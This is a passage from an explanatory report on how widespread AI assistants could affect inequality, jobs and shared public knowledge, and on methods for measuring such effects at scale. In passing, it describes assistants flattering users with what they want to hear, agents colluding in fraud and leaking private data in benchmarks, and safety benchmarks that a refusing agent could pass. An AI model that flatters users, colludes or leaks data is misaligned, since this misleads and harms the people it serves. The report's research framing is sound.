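ChatGPT's spread is also a poor guide to who has an assistant that can act for them, because only about 3 per cent as many people use OpenAI's agents each week as use ChatGPT. Sharp and colleagues say that the uses of agents most likely to drive inequality, such as automated negotiation, are largely unmeasured. They recommend collecting figures on agent use by income and geography, and comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks. Until researchers do this, nobody can say with much confidence whether agents are widening the gap between rich and poor. Their effect on inequalities related to language is also uncertain, because the research that Gabriel and colleagues discuss concerns older voice assistants.

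### Jobs and uneven adoption

Shavit and colleagues discuss labour displacement and differential adoption together. They expect assistants to affect work more than earlier AI did, because a system that can gather context and adapt to the unexpected makes more tasks routine enough to automate. Workers who keep their jobs can still earn less. A bookkeeper who charges £40 an hour because few people can prepare accounts may have to charge £20 once many people can do it with an assistant, which would save her customers £20 an hour.

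Assistants could give a small firm expertise that it couldn't previously afford. But a large firm can run more of them and may have its own data to train them on. Shavit and colleagues don't predict which effect will be stronger. They add that similar firms may fare differently depending on which tasks assistants learn to do reliably first. For example, one accountancy firm might specialise in tax returns and another in inspecting warehouses. If assistants become reliable at tax returns first, the first firm can cut its prices and expand while the second has to wait.

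Within firms, some studies have found that AI helps less experienced workers most. Suppose a trainee at a call centre resolves 20 cases a day and an experienced colleague resolves 30. A program that suggests answers raises these figures to 26 and 31, which halves the gap. Sharp and colleagues cite several such studies, but point out that in them people did the work and used AI as a tool. If an assistant could resolve 28 cases a day on its own, the employer might keep the experienced worker for difficult cases and stop hiring trainees.

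Some signs of this have already appeared. Sharp and colleagues cite research that found that, in industries exposed to AI, hiring of junior staff declined while senior employment held steady or grew. Other studies found little change across the economy, and most of the evidence predates the use of agents.

### How assistants could narrow the gaps

Developers have a commercial reason to offer cheap or free assistants, since these attract users. Prices for a given level of ability have also been falling. Suppose a basic assistant costs £20 a month and a premium one £200, and both prices fall by 90 per cent. Someone with £20 a month to spend can now have the premium assistant, while someone with £200 can have ten. The poorer user gets much better help with learning Spanish or checking a tax bill, but may still be at a disadvantage when both apply for the same flat.

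Quality gaps between assistants should matter less for tasks where a basic assistant is good enough. If a basic assistant can book a dentist appointment correctly, a more advanced one can't do much better. Gaps should matter more in negotiation, where how good an assistant needs to be depends on how capable the other side is.

Assistants could also help people deal with companies. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could offer ordinary users the sort of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent might challenge an unfair charge or move its user's data to a rival service. Many companies benefit because customers don't have time to do such things. A customer with a basic assistant may be worse off than one with a premium assistant but still better off than before.

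An assistant is of little use to its user if companies won't deal with it. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* have restricted automated access in their terms of service. There are legitimate reasons to block some agents, such as fraud or the cost of extra traffic. But a company that blocks outside agents can also steer customers towards its own, which may serve the company's interests rather than the customers'.

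People without assistants can benefit too. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) initially reported that people in a bargaining experiment who chose not to use an AI delegate received better offers when others in the group could use one. A later version calls the gains to individuals only suggestive. The effect is plausible where a deal can benefit everybody and the delegates are good at finding one, but it can't happen when people compete for a single flat.

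### Two deployments that both pass

Suppose two developers test their bargaining assistants against the same simulated opponent. The checklist requires each assistant to win at least half of the gain from a deal, and they win 52 and 60 per cent, so both pass. The two assistants then bargain with each other over a gain of £100, so they can't both win more than £50. The weaker one gets £42 for its user and the stronger one gets £58. Neither developer's checklist records the £16 difference, because neither test included the other assistant.

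Raising the pass mark to 55 per cent would keep the weaker assistant off the market. If its user couldn't afford the stronger one, she would then have no assistant. If the developer of the stronger assistant improved it, it would pass by a wider margin and the gap would grow.

A checklist can still catch the worst failures. An agent that exceeds its user's budget leaves evidence in its log, and the suitability test that OpenAI recommends should reveal the problem before release. Such tests can set a minimum standard for people who have an assistant, but they can't help the applicant whose chance of getting the flat has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because he has no assistant to test.

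## Effects on shared information

People with and without assistants draw on much of the same public information. Suppose an online boiler forum for homeowners holds 1,000 correct answers, and a tenth of them go out of date each year as manufacturers change their models. If members add 100 answers a year, the total stays at 1,000. If they add only 20, it shrinks towards 200, where the new answers would replace the tenth that go out of date. The decline is slow enough to miss, with 920 correct answers left after one year and about 670 after five.

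Reading shared information doesn't use it up, but it gets worse when people stop adding to it or when bad answers make good ones hard to find. It can also narrow if everyone sees the same small part of it.

### Bad information, bias and propaganda

Gabriel and colleagues' chapter on misinformation is partly about the quantity of misinformation. If a forum has 1,000 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, a reader who picks an answer at random has a 91 per cent chance of getting a correct one. If people use assistants to post another 900 wrong answers, that chance falls to 50 per cent, even though all the correct answers are still there. Readers may then doubt the correct answers too, and depend more on their assistants to sort through them all.

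That dependence is also risky because people readily believe sources they trust. Someone whose assistant has managed their calendar well for a year may also believe what it tells them about vaccines.

Assistants may also learn to tell people what they want to hear, because developers train them partly on users' ratings of their answers. Suppose two neighbours ask about a planned bypass, and their assistants have information about their preferences. The neighbour who hates traffic is told about the quieter high street, while the one who loves the countryside is told about the lost fields. Both answers are true, but the neighbours arrive at the public meeting with different facts, an effect often called a filter bubble. Gabriel and colleagues fear that many such conversations could entrench people's views and leave them with little shared knowledge to argue from.

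Finally, propagandists could use assistants to tailor messages to each person and repeat them over months. Researchers would struggle to find a false story that an assistant words differently in every private conversation, though they can find one that thousands of people share on social media.

Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about how common misinformation is on social media and whether it changes political beliefs. The 2024 elections were an early test for AI, and some people did use it to deceive, as in the automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from 2024, found no intent to deceive in half of them, and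 argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

The predicted flood of election fakes therefore didn't arrive that year. However, these figures cover only content that people published, not what chatbots told voters in private. The 2024 results are also weak evidence about later elections, because few people then had an assistant that could run a social media account by itself.

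### Assistants that read what assistants wrote

An assistant often answers a question by searching the web, reading several pages and summarising them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). AI now writes some of those pages. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. A detection program classified 38.9 per cent of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7 per cent in June. Such programs make mistakes, so both figures are estimates.

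Copying from copies can lose information by chance. Suppose ten articles recommend boilers, and only one of them mentions a small manufacturer. Assistants then write ten new articles, each based on one of the old ones picked at random. The chance that none of the new articles mentions the small manufacturer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If that happens and the new articles replace the old ones, later articles copied from them can't mention it either.

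Druck and Smith simulated this with real questions and web pages. A model read the pages and answered the same question ten times. It then expanded one of its answers into an article, which became a source for the next round. In the most realistic version, the article went into a searchable pool and competed with the original pages. In other versions, the model's articles replaced the original pages one at a time or all at once.

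The researchers counted a question as "collapsed" when its ten answers had become essentially the same. For comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, all ten answers had to name the same set of things. For other questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, a language model had to judge that the two answers in every pair it checked were paraphrases of each other.

| Model and type of question | How the model's articles joined the sources | Questions | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
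|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, comparisons | Added to a searchable pool | 742 | 7% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2, other questions | Added to a searchable pool | 102 | 8% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, comparisons | Replaced one page per round | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparisons | Replaced one page per round | 60 | 2% | 92% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. Chance played a large part in which answers survived. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, ended with different sets of names. In a run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers and in none of the last.

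Collapse also began sooner than copying errors alone would explain. In one experiment, 23 per cent of comparisons had collapsed after the model's own article replaced a single page, compared with 29 per cent when its articles replaced every page. The models cited 38.9 per cent of their own articles, but only 9.4 per cent of the other AI-written pages and 7.4 per cent of the human-written ones. Their own articles answered the question more directly, but even among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own almost three times as often as the others.

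This is good evidence that the loop can happen, but it doesn't show that the loop is happening now. After the first round, only the model published anything new in the simulation, and its articles answered exactly the question it would be asked next. Druck and Smith also didn't test whether one company's model favours text written by another company's model. In one experiment, about 40 per cent of the original pages were already AI-written, yet only 3 per cent of the questions had collapsed at the start, so ordinary AI-written pages hadn't yet produced the effect. Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, which has its own tool for tracking prompts and therefore a commercial interest in how AI systems choose what to cite.

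### The same few answers for everyone

Answers can become too similar even if assistants never read one another's work. In Druck and Smith's tests, details that appeared in only some of the source pages generally appeared in a larger share of the answers than of the pages. Suppose 600 of 1,000 heating engineers prefer one make of boiler and 400 prefer another. An assistant that always recommends the majority's choice gives each user a defensible answer, but it sends all of them to the first make. Online forums then fill with reviews of that boiler, and nobody learns whether the other would have lasted longer.

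Experiments have found this kind of convergence among users. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received ideas from a language model wrote short stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike than those of writers who had no help. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT also produced much more similar work. The 2025 experiment was a small laboratory study, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in everyday writing.

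Using different companies' assistants may not restore much variety. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answer is further evidence that different models respond alike.

Similar answers are welcome when a question has one right answer, such as what to do if you smell gas, but they are more harmful when people learn by trying different things and comparing the results. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a mathematical model to study this in systems that collect what people believe and feed it back to them. They find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people worse at learning about at least one subject. They also find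 that a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning, however its designers weight the information it collects. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured how much variety people lose in practice when they all consult a few assistants.

### Questions that nobody asks in public

Someone whose boiler shows an unfamiliar fault code might once have asked on an online forum, and the reply would have helped the next person with the same fault. If an assistant solves the problem, the solution usually stays in a private conversation.

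The best evidence of this change comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and answer one another's. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was 25 per cent lower than the comparison predicted, and the average shortfall over those six months was 15 per cent.

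The comparison matters because Stack Overflow had already been losing about 7,000 weekly posts each year since 2016. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, it lost about 20,000, almost three years' worth at the earlier rate. The researchers consider the 25 per cent estimate a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions about 30 programming languages for three years after ChatGPT's release. By the end, the number of questions was about 80 per cent below the earlier trend. Among questions about Python, a popular language, the share of basic questions fell from 33 to about 7 per cent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

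These are shares of a much smaller total, so a larger share of advanced questions doesn't mean that more of them are being asked. If Python questions also fell by 80 per cent, there would now be 20 for every 100 asked before. Basic questions would have fallen from 33 to about one and advanced ones from 15 to 11, so even the harder knowledge would be accumulating more slowly.

Researchers disagree about which users left Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among new and experienced users, and no significant change in how readers rated the posts. Later studies described in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the decline was concentrated among newer users and that the remaining questions were more complex. The findings may differ partly because the studies covered different periods, the first only six months. Readers'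 votes also don't measure how difficult a question is.

The three-year figure is less certain than the six-month one because Han and colleagues had no comparison site. Other changes, such as companies hiring fewer junior programmers, may have contributed to the decline. The fall in questions also overstates the loss of knowledge if many of the unasked questions already had answers on the site. People don't seem to have abandoned online communities in general, since Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people go more for conversation, had no comparable decline.

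The evidence from Wikipedia is similar but thinner. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues found in 2025 that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article. Comparing subjects helps separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline across the whole site. It can't easily separate ChatGPT's effect from that of search engines, which also show summaries that make a visit unnecessary. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how Google's summaries draw on Wikipedia while reducing the need to visit it.

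Language models could also increase public contributions. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* points out that the models might help people answer a wider range of one another's questions. On Stack Overflow, which banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, any such help has been too small to prevent the decline.

### How private advice could erode public knowledge

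Acemoglu and colleagues model where this could lead. In their model, each person has to make two judgements, one about something general, such as how boilers work, and one about their own case, such as what is wrong with their own boiler. In the simplest version, they succeed only if both judgements are close enough to the truth.

Someone who investigates the fault produces a private signal, which is evidence about their own boiler, and a faint public signal about boilers in general. The community combines everyone's public signals for later users. But each person's contribution is so small that they ignore it when they decide how hard to try. The public signal is therefore an externality, in this case a welcome one. A person's expected benefit is

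P(X) × P(Y) − e^α/α

where X is the precision of shared knowledge, Y is the precision of the person's information about their own case, and P is the chance that a judgement of that precision is close enough. The last term is the cost of effort e. The number α is greater than 1 and determines how steeply that cost rises.

An AI assistant directly improves the advice a person has, so they gain less by investigating further. Better shared knowledge makes investigating more worthwhile, because a clue about a particular boiler is more useful to someone who understands boilers in general.

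Shared knowledge also goes out of date, so the next generation inherits

X_next = 1 / [1/(X + ce) + D]

where c is how much people's effort adds to shared knowledge and D is how fast the world changes. If shared knowledge is to stay the same, X_next must equal X. When X is small, this requires effort roughly proportional to X².

The effort people choose depends on ε, the elasticity of effort, which equals 1/(α − 1). If the reward for extra effort falls by 1 per cent, people reduce their effort by about ε per cent. When X is small, the reward is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2).

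Suppose scarce knowledge halves, and maintaining it then takes only a quarter of the effort it did before. If ε is 2, people's effort falls only by half, which is still more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, above the dividing line of 4, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

When ε is above 4, a community can settle either at a high level of knowledge or at none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate assistants raise the starting level needed to avoid collapse, and beyond a critical accuracy, every community ends with no shared knowledge. When ε is below 4, knowledge doesn't collapse in this way, but more accurate assistants still reduce how much the community knows in the long run.

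People on either side of the line can therefore end up worse off as assistants improve. The table illustrates this with invented numbers that don't account for effort.

| Assistant, in the long run | Right about boilers in general | Right about their own boiler | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Fairly accurate | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Very accurate | 50% | 99% | 49.5% |

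A fairly accurate assistant helps because people learn a lot about their own boilers and lose only a little general knowledge. Going from fairly to very accurate adds just 9 percentage points to what they know about their own boilers, but reduces general knowledge by 30 points. The first people to use the very accurate assistant would do well because they would inherit the old 90 per cent level of general knowledge, and so would be right about both their boilers and the general facts 89 per cent of the time. Each later generation would also be right to use it, since no single person could restore the shared knowledge by working harder.

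### How likely is a collapse?

Nobody has measured the elasticity the trap depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that it probably varies widely between occupations. Doctors have to train and keep up with their field to hold a licence, however good their assistants become. A hobbyist who wants a working script may stop learning once an assistant can write it. An elasticity above 4 is also a strong response, since a 10 per cent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third or more.

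The Stack Overflow figures don't settle the question because, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats or company documents without reducing it. People without access to those documents would still lose information, but this wouldn't show that programmers were learning less. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find.

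AI can also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that other scientists can use. They call the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge the model's most vulnerable one. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period. In the worst case, the community then settles at a low level of knowledge rather than at none, and more accurate personal advice still reduces that level. But the extension doesn't let AI discover more as its advice improves. If its discoveries grew fast enough, shared knowledge could increase.

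The model also replaces the whole population at once. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and that people want different things. She argues that including such differences would change the model's conclusions about when knowledge is stable. For example, a retired engineer who enjoys explaining boilers may keep doing so even if younger people have little reason to learn.

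Assistants also bring a large benefit to weigh against these losses. Suppose 1,000 people have a boiler fault this winter, and the forum would have helped 300 of them. If assistants help 900, another 600 people have heating, including some who wouldn't have known how to describe the fault to a stranger. In the model, such gains justify using assistants up to a point. The harm comes later, when new boilers appear and too few people have published what they learned about them.

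Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching for a decline in the quality of AI advice in fields where public contributions have fallen. That would test their version of the argument, in which assistants depend on the knowledge they erode. In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, an assistant's accuracy is fixed, but people become less able to use its advice. Users could therefore make worse decisions without any decline in the quality of the advice, and Kallel and El Louadi's test would miss this.

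Past predictions that a new technology would ruin people's minds are another reason for caution. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, but writing let people share far more than they could remember. Kallel and El Louadi note that, unlike writing, assistants can replace the reasoning itself as well as store its results. The decline in public questions is well established for programming, but a general collapse of knowledge remains a theoretical possibility.

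### A perfect score on every question

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 boiler questions and it answers all of them correctly. The test uses web pages that exist today, so it can't include articles that people will write next year from the assistant's answers. Those articles could cause a collapse even if they contained no errors. In Druck and Smith's simulations, GPT-5.2 rated the models' own articles and the original pages as equally accurate.

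The test also scores each answer separately. An assistant that recommends the same good boiler to everyone gets the same score as one that spreads its recommendations across five equally good boilers. An examiner would have to compare the answers given to many users to tell the two assistants apart.

The test also doesn't record questions that users would otherwise have asked in public. If the developer raises the assistant's score from 90 to 100, the assistant becomes more useful, but its users have even less reason to visit the forum. A forum that receives only 20 new answers a year still has about 670 correct answers after five years, so the developer could repeat the test every year without seeing much change.

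## Measuring effects that appear only at scale

A developer can get better evidence than a test score by running a trial in which some people get the assistant and others don't. Suppose 100 of the 200 people in a trial get an assistant that bargains so well that each user wins £10 from a different person in the other group. Each user is then £10 richer and each of the others £10 poorer, so the measured benefit is £20 a person, even though the 200 people together have the same amount of money as before.

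The developer might expect a full release to make all 200 people £20 better off, or £4,000 in total. But once everybody has the assistant, nobody is left to win from, so the gain is zero. A smaller trial would still mislead. Ten users would win £10 each from the other 190 people, who would lose about 53p each, so the measured benefit would be £10.53 per user.

The trial uses people without an assistant to estimate how everyone would have fared if assistants didn't exist, but other people's assistants have already affected that group. Economists call this a spillover, meaning an effect of one person's use on other people. Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If users tell their neighbours how to fix a boiler, the neighbours gain too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks.

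### Randomising whole towns

Researchers can reveal spillovers by choosing both towns and people at random. For example, they could give the assistant to nobody in some towns, to half the people in others and to everyone in the rest.

| Share of the town with an assistant | Average gain for people with one | Average gain for people without one | Average for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £0 | £0 |
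| Half | £10 | −£10 | £0 |
| All | £0 | – | £0 |

The town averages show that the assistant adds nothing overall. People without the assistant are £10 worse off where half their neighbours have it than where nobody does, and that difference is the spillover. An ordinary trial would produce only the middle row.

Crépon and colleagues used a design like this in a 2013 study of job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose whether to offer help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible people. After eight months, people who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But part of that gain came at the expense of those who weren't offered help, especially where jobs were scarce, and the programme seemed to have very little net benefit. An assistant that writes job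 applications could also help its users partly at the expense of other job seekers.

These experiments need many towns, because people in the same town share an economy and their results tend to be correlated. The formula for correlated chatbots applies here too. If the correlation between the results of two people in the same town is 0.05, then 20 towns of 1,000 people each provide about as much information as 390 independent people (20,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05)).

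The towns also have to be fairly separate. Restaurant tables are local, but people everywhere may want the same concert tickets. If assistants in one town buy them, people in the comparison towns lose out too, and the experiment understates the harm.

In an online market, the operator can instead switch a feature on and off for everybody, as ride-hailing companies do when they test changes. The restaurant town's booking site could allow three reservations per party in some weeks and one in others, then compare how many parties found a table. This works only if one week's rule doesn't affect behaviour in the next, but a party that couldn't get a table one week may book earlier the following week.

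### Simulating many agents

Simulations avoid the need to recruit whole towns. Researchers can change the size of a population, rerun the simulation 100 times and try rules that would be dangerous to test on real people. In Willis and colleagues' 2026 simulation of 512 users, for example, selfish instructions took over in large groups. Researchers have all the data because the simulation generates it, but none of it comes from actual users.

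One way to check a simulation is to compare its agents' behaviour with that of real people. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and used each interview to build an agent that simulated that person. The agents reproduced the people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive for individual opinions, but it doesn't show that 1,000 such agents would trade or queue as 1,000 people do.

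Researchers can also check a simulation against a real market. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, differences between sellers usually weakened collusion. At German petrol stations, margins rose only where every local competitor used a pricing algorithm. The two findings are consistent, which makes the mechanism more believable but doesn't validate the size of the simulated price rise.

Exact forecasts are particularly unreliable near a threshold. Suppose a simulation predicts 97 complaints a day for an office that can handle 100. By the earlier queueing formula, a complaint would take a third of a day on average. If the true number is 3 per cent higher than predicted, the average rises to about 11 days. A simulation can therefore correctly show that a threshold exists but still be badly wrong about what happens next year.

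### What current benchmarks cover

Developers also test agents on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 that measure how safely agents behave. Nine of these focus mainly on risks from interactions between agents, more than focus on any other category of risk.

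The nine benchmarks cover less than their number suggests. All of them run in isolated test environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. Six measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent could do well on them by refusing to do anything. According to Li and colleagues, no benchmark yet tests failures that spread between agents in real deployments, or the risks that develop as deployed agents coordinate over long periods.

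The benchmarks find problems that a narrower test would miss. One, AgentLeak, tests whether groups of agents reveal private information in fields such as healthcare and finance. Checking only the agents' final output missed 41.7 per cent of the violations, because agents also leaked information in their messages to one another. In another benchmark, financial fraud on simulated social platforms was roughly twice as successful when agents colluded.

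Even so, these tests use agents that researchers have grouped together, not strangers' assistants that happen to use the same booking site. Three more benchmarks cover "environment and ecosystem" risks, but they test agents that control simulated robots, mostly in households. They wouldn't detect a growing queue at a court or a shrinking public forum.

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the models ranked similarly across them. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). None of these four benchmarks focused on interactions between agents, so rankings might agree more closely across the nine that do.

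### Releasing an assistant in stages

A developer can learn more from a launch by releasing its assistant in some places before others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) compares this kind of field test to clinical drug trials, which start small and expand gradually.

Suppose complaints to the council rise from 90 to 108 a day in towns that get an assistant in March, and from 90 to 95 in towns that don't get it until September. If all the towns would otherwise have changed in the same way, the assistant caused 13 of the 18 extra complaints. The study needs data from both the developer, which knows who has the assistant, and the councils, which have the complaint records. Choosing the first towns at random also helps, because towns where demand is strongest may already have been changing faster.

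A ban can create a similar comparison by accident. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased.

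The ban shows how hard it is to keep assistants out of a comparison group. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had the same difficulty with the sites they compared with Stack Overflow. Four weeks is also too short to see how institutions adapt. A court may take years to change its rules, and by then the comparison towns will probably have the assistant too.

### What companies can see in their own records

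A developer's usage records show what people ask assistants to do. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise conversations with Claude, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar summaries and hides groups below a minimum size, so analysts see general patterns rather than individual conversations.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across accounts did. Since 2025, Anthropic has also used Clio to report what kinds of work people do with Claude.

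Protecting privacy this way makes rare harms harder to find. A failure that affects one user in a million each week would affect about 35 users of OpenAI's agents, and a group that small might never appear in the results. Keeping more detail would help investigators but expose people who had told an assistant about an illness or a debt.

The records also contain little information about people outside the conversation, such as the parties left without a table. Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI, and usage data can't show directly how assistants affect them.

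Each developer sees only its own users. Suppose 90 of the town's 300 parties try to book three tables each and the rest try to book one. The 90 use assistants from three developers, with 30 of them on each. The town has 400 tables, enough for 50 parties to triple-book, so each developer might conclude that there is no problem. But together the 300 parties try to book 480 tables.

The developers could find the total without revealing their own figures. The first adds a secret random number, say 1,000, to its 30 customers and passes 1,030 to the second. The second adds its 30 and passes 1,060 to the third, which adds its 30 and returns 1,090 to the first. The first subtracts 1,000 and announces a total of 90. The method protects commercial secrets as long as the developers don't work together to uncover one another's figures. But it can't stop a developer from lying, and it double-counts anyone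 who uses two assistants.

A company can also refuse to take part. It decides which results to publish, and outsiders can't check them without access to the records. Researchers can study public posts without the company's cooperation. Casper and Mindermann describe a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues of a ChatGPT discussion forum on Reddit. Posts about attachment to the chatbot and emotional dependence on it rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. People who post on such a forum aren't typical users, though, so the study is more useful as an early warning than as an estimate of how many people are affected.

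### Incident reports and public statistics

Incident reports can show how a harm happens, and public statistics or surveys can show how common it is. Casper and Mindermann give two examples from research on sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, reported that realistic AI-made abuse videos increased by more than 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. A UNICEF study reported that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

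The charity can count only what its analysts find, and its percentage is so large partly because it had found just 13 such videos in 2024. The UNICEF figure comes from children's own accounts, so it can include images that no analyst saw. These harms come from image generators rather than assistants that act for their users, but combining analysts' counts with people's own accounts could also help measure the effects of assistants.

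Incident reporting would work badly for harms that nobody connects with an assistant, even if the law required it. The number of reports may also rise because more people are looking for incidents.

Public statistics include people who never complain, but they seldom record whether an assistant was involved. American federal courts, for example, record which plaintiffs have no lawyer but not which of them used AI, so Shah and Levy had to rely on a detection program.

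### Separating assistants from other changes

Assistants are spreading while economies, laws and other technologies also change. If complaints to a council rise by 20 per cent in a year, assistants may be the cause, but so may a tax increase. One test is whether the rise is greatest where assistants help most, as Shah and Levy found with self-represented court cases. A tax increase would probably not produce that pattern.

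Comparisons of this kind miss any effect that everyone shares. Suppose assistants reduce junior hiring by 2 per cent in every city, because firms expect to need fewer trainees, and by another 1 per cent in cities where most firms already use assistants. A comparison between cities finds only the extra 1 per cent. The other 2 per cent is hard to tell from a national downturn. Data from before assistants became common can help, but only if somebody collected it.

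### Who should do the measuring

The French job-placement study gives some support to Gabriel and colleagues' view that small controlled experiments alone can't model effects on a whole society. The study covered 235 labour markets and could measure who gained and who lost over several months, but not how employers would change their recruitment if the programme became permanent. Large experiments can still test parts of the problem, such as whether some people gain at others' expense.

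In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a framework for evaluating AI systems at three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. They consider model developers best placed to evaluate the first layer and product developers the second. For effects on society, they look mainly to governments and other bodies that represent the public.

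This division makes sense because public bodies have less reason to hide a bad result and can study people who don't use assistants. But a statistics office can't tell which complaints came from assistants unless companies share data or people answer a survey. Casper and Mindermann say that current research greatly neglects AI's effects on society, and that these effects are hard to measure with confidence because they are so widespread.

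### What 272 experts expect

Where measurements are missing, expert judgement is a weak substitute. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For risks from interactions between AI agents, 109 said they had relevant expertise.

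Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 points would have an average rating of 3, or "substantial", which meant 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion.

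Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which scored between 3.44 and 3.49 assuming nobody takes new measures against AI risks. But the experts gave all 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures.

In their comments on multi-agent risks, the experts differed widely. One feared that people would lose track of millions of agents while becoming too dependent on them to switch them off. Another thought that interactions between agents mostly make other risks worse, and that transparency and controls on deployed systems could limit the harm. A third raised a rating for education from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other experts' comments. Across the survey, average scores clustered around "substantial",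 but experts disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe.

The ranking doesn't show that aggregate effects are a minor concern. Its top five included races between AI developers, concentration of power and false information, all of which can involve many deployments. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but had no category for time wasted in queues or knowledge that people stop sharing.

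The 5 per cent figure is an average of opinions, not a measured frequency. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed less about who has moderate responsibility. One example from Saeri and colleagues is whether companies that supply computing power should be responsible for harm caused by interactions between agents. They say more data wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how directly someone must contribute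 to a harm before they are liable.

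## Rules for the whole population of assistants

Who can act against a harm between agents depends on where the agents meet. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers according to the rules the agents share. The examples in the table come from the restaurant town.

| Tier | Example | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A restaurant chain's own booking and stock agents | The chain |
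| Federated governance | Many people's assistants on one booking site | The site, or its members together |
| Open environment | Assistants that phone and email restaurants directly | Nobody alone |

A company can misjudge which tier it is in. For example, a shop may build a refund agent for human customers and believe it controls the whole system. But once a customer sends an assistant to request the refund, the shop is dealing with an agent it doesn't control.

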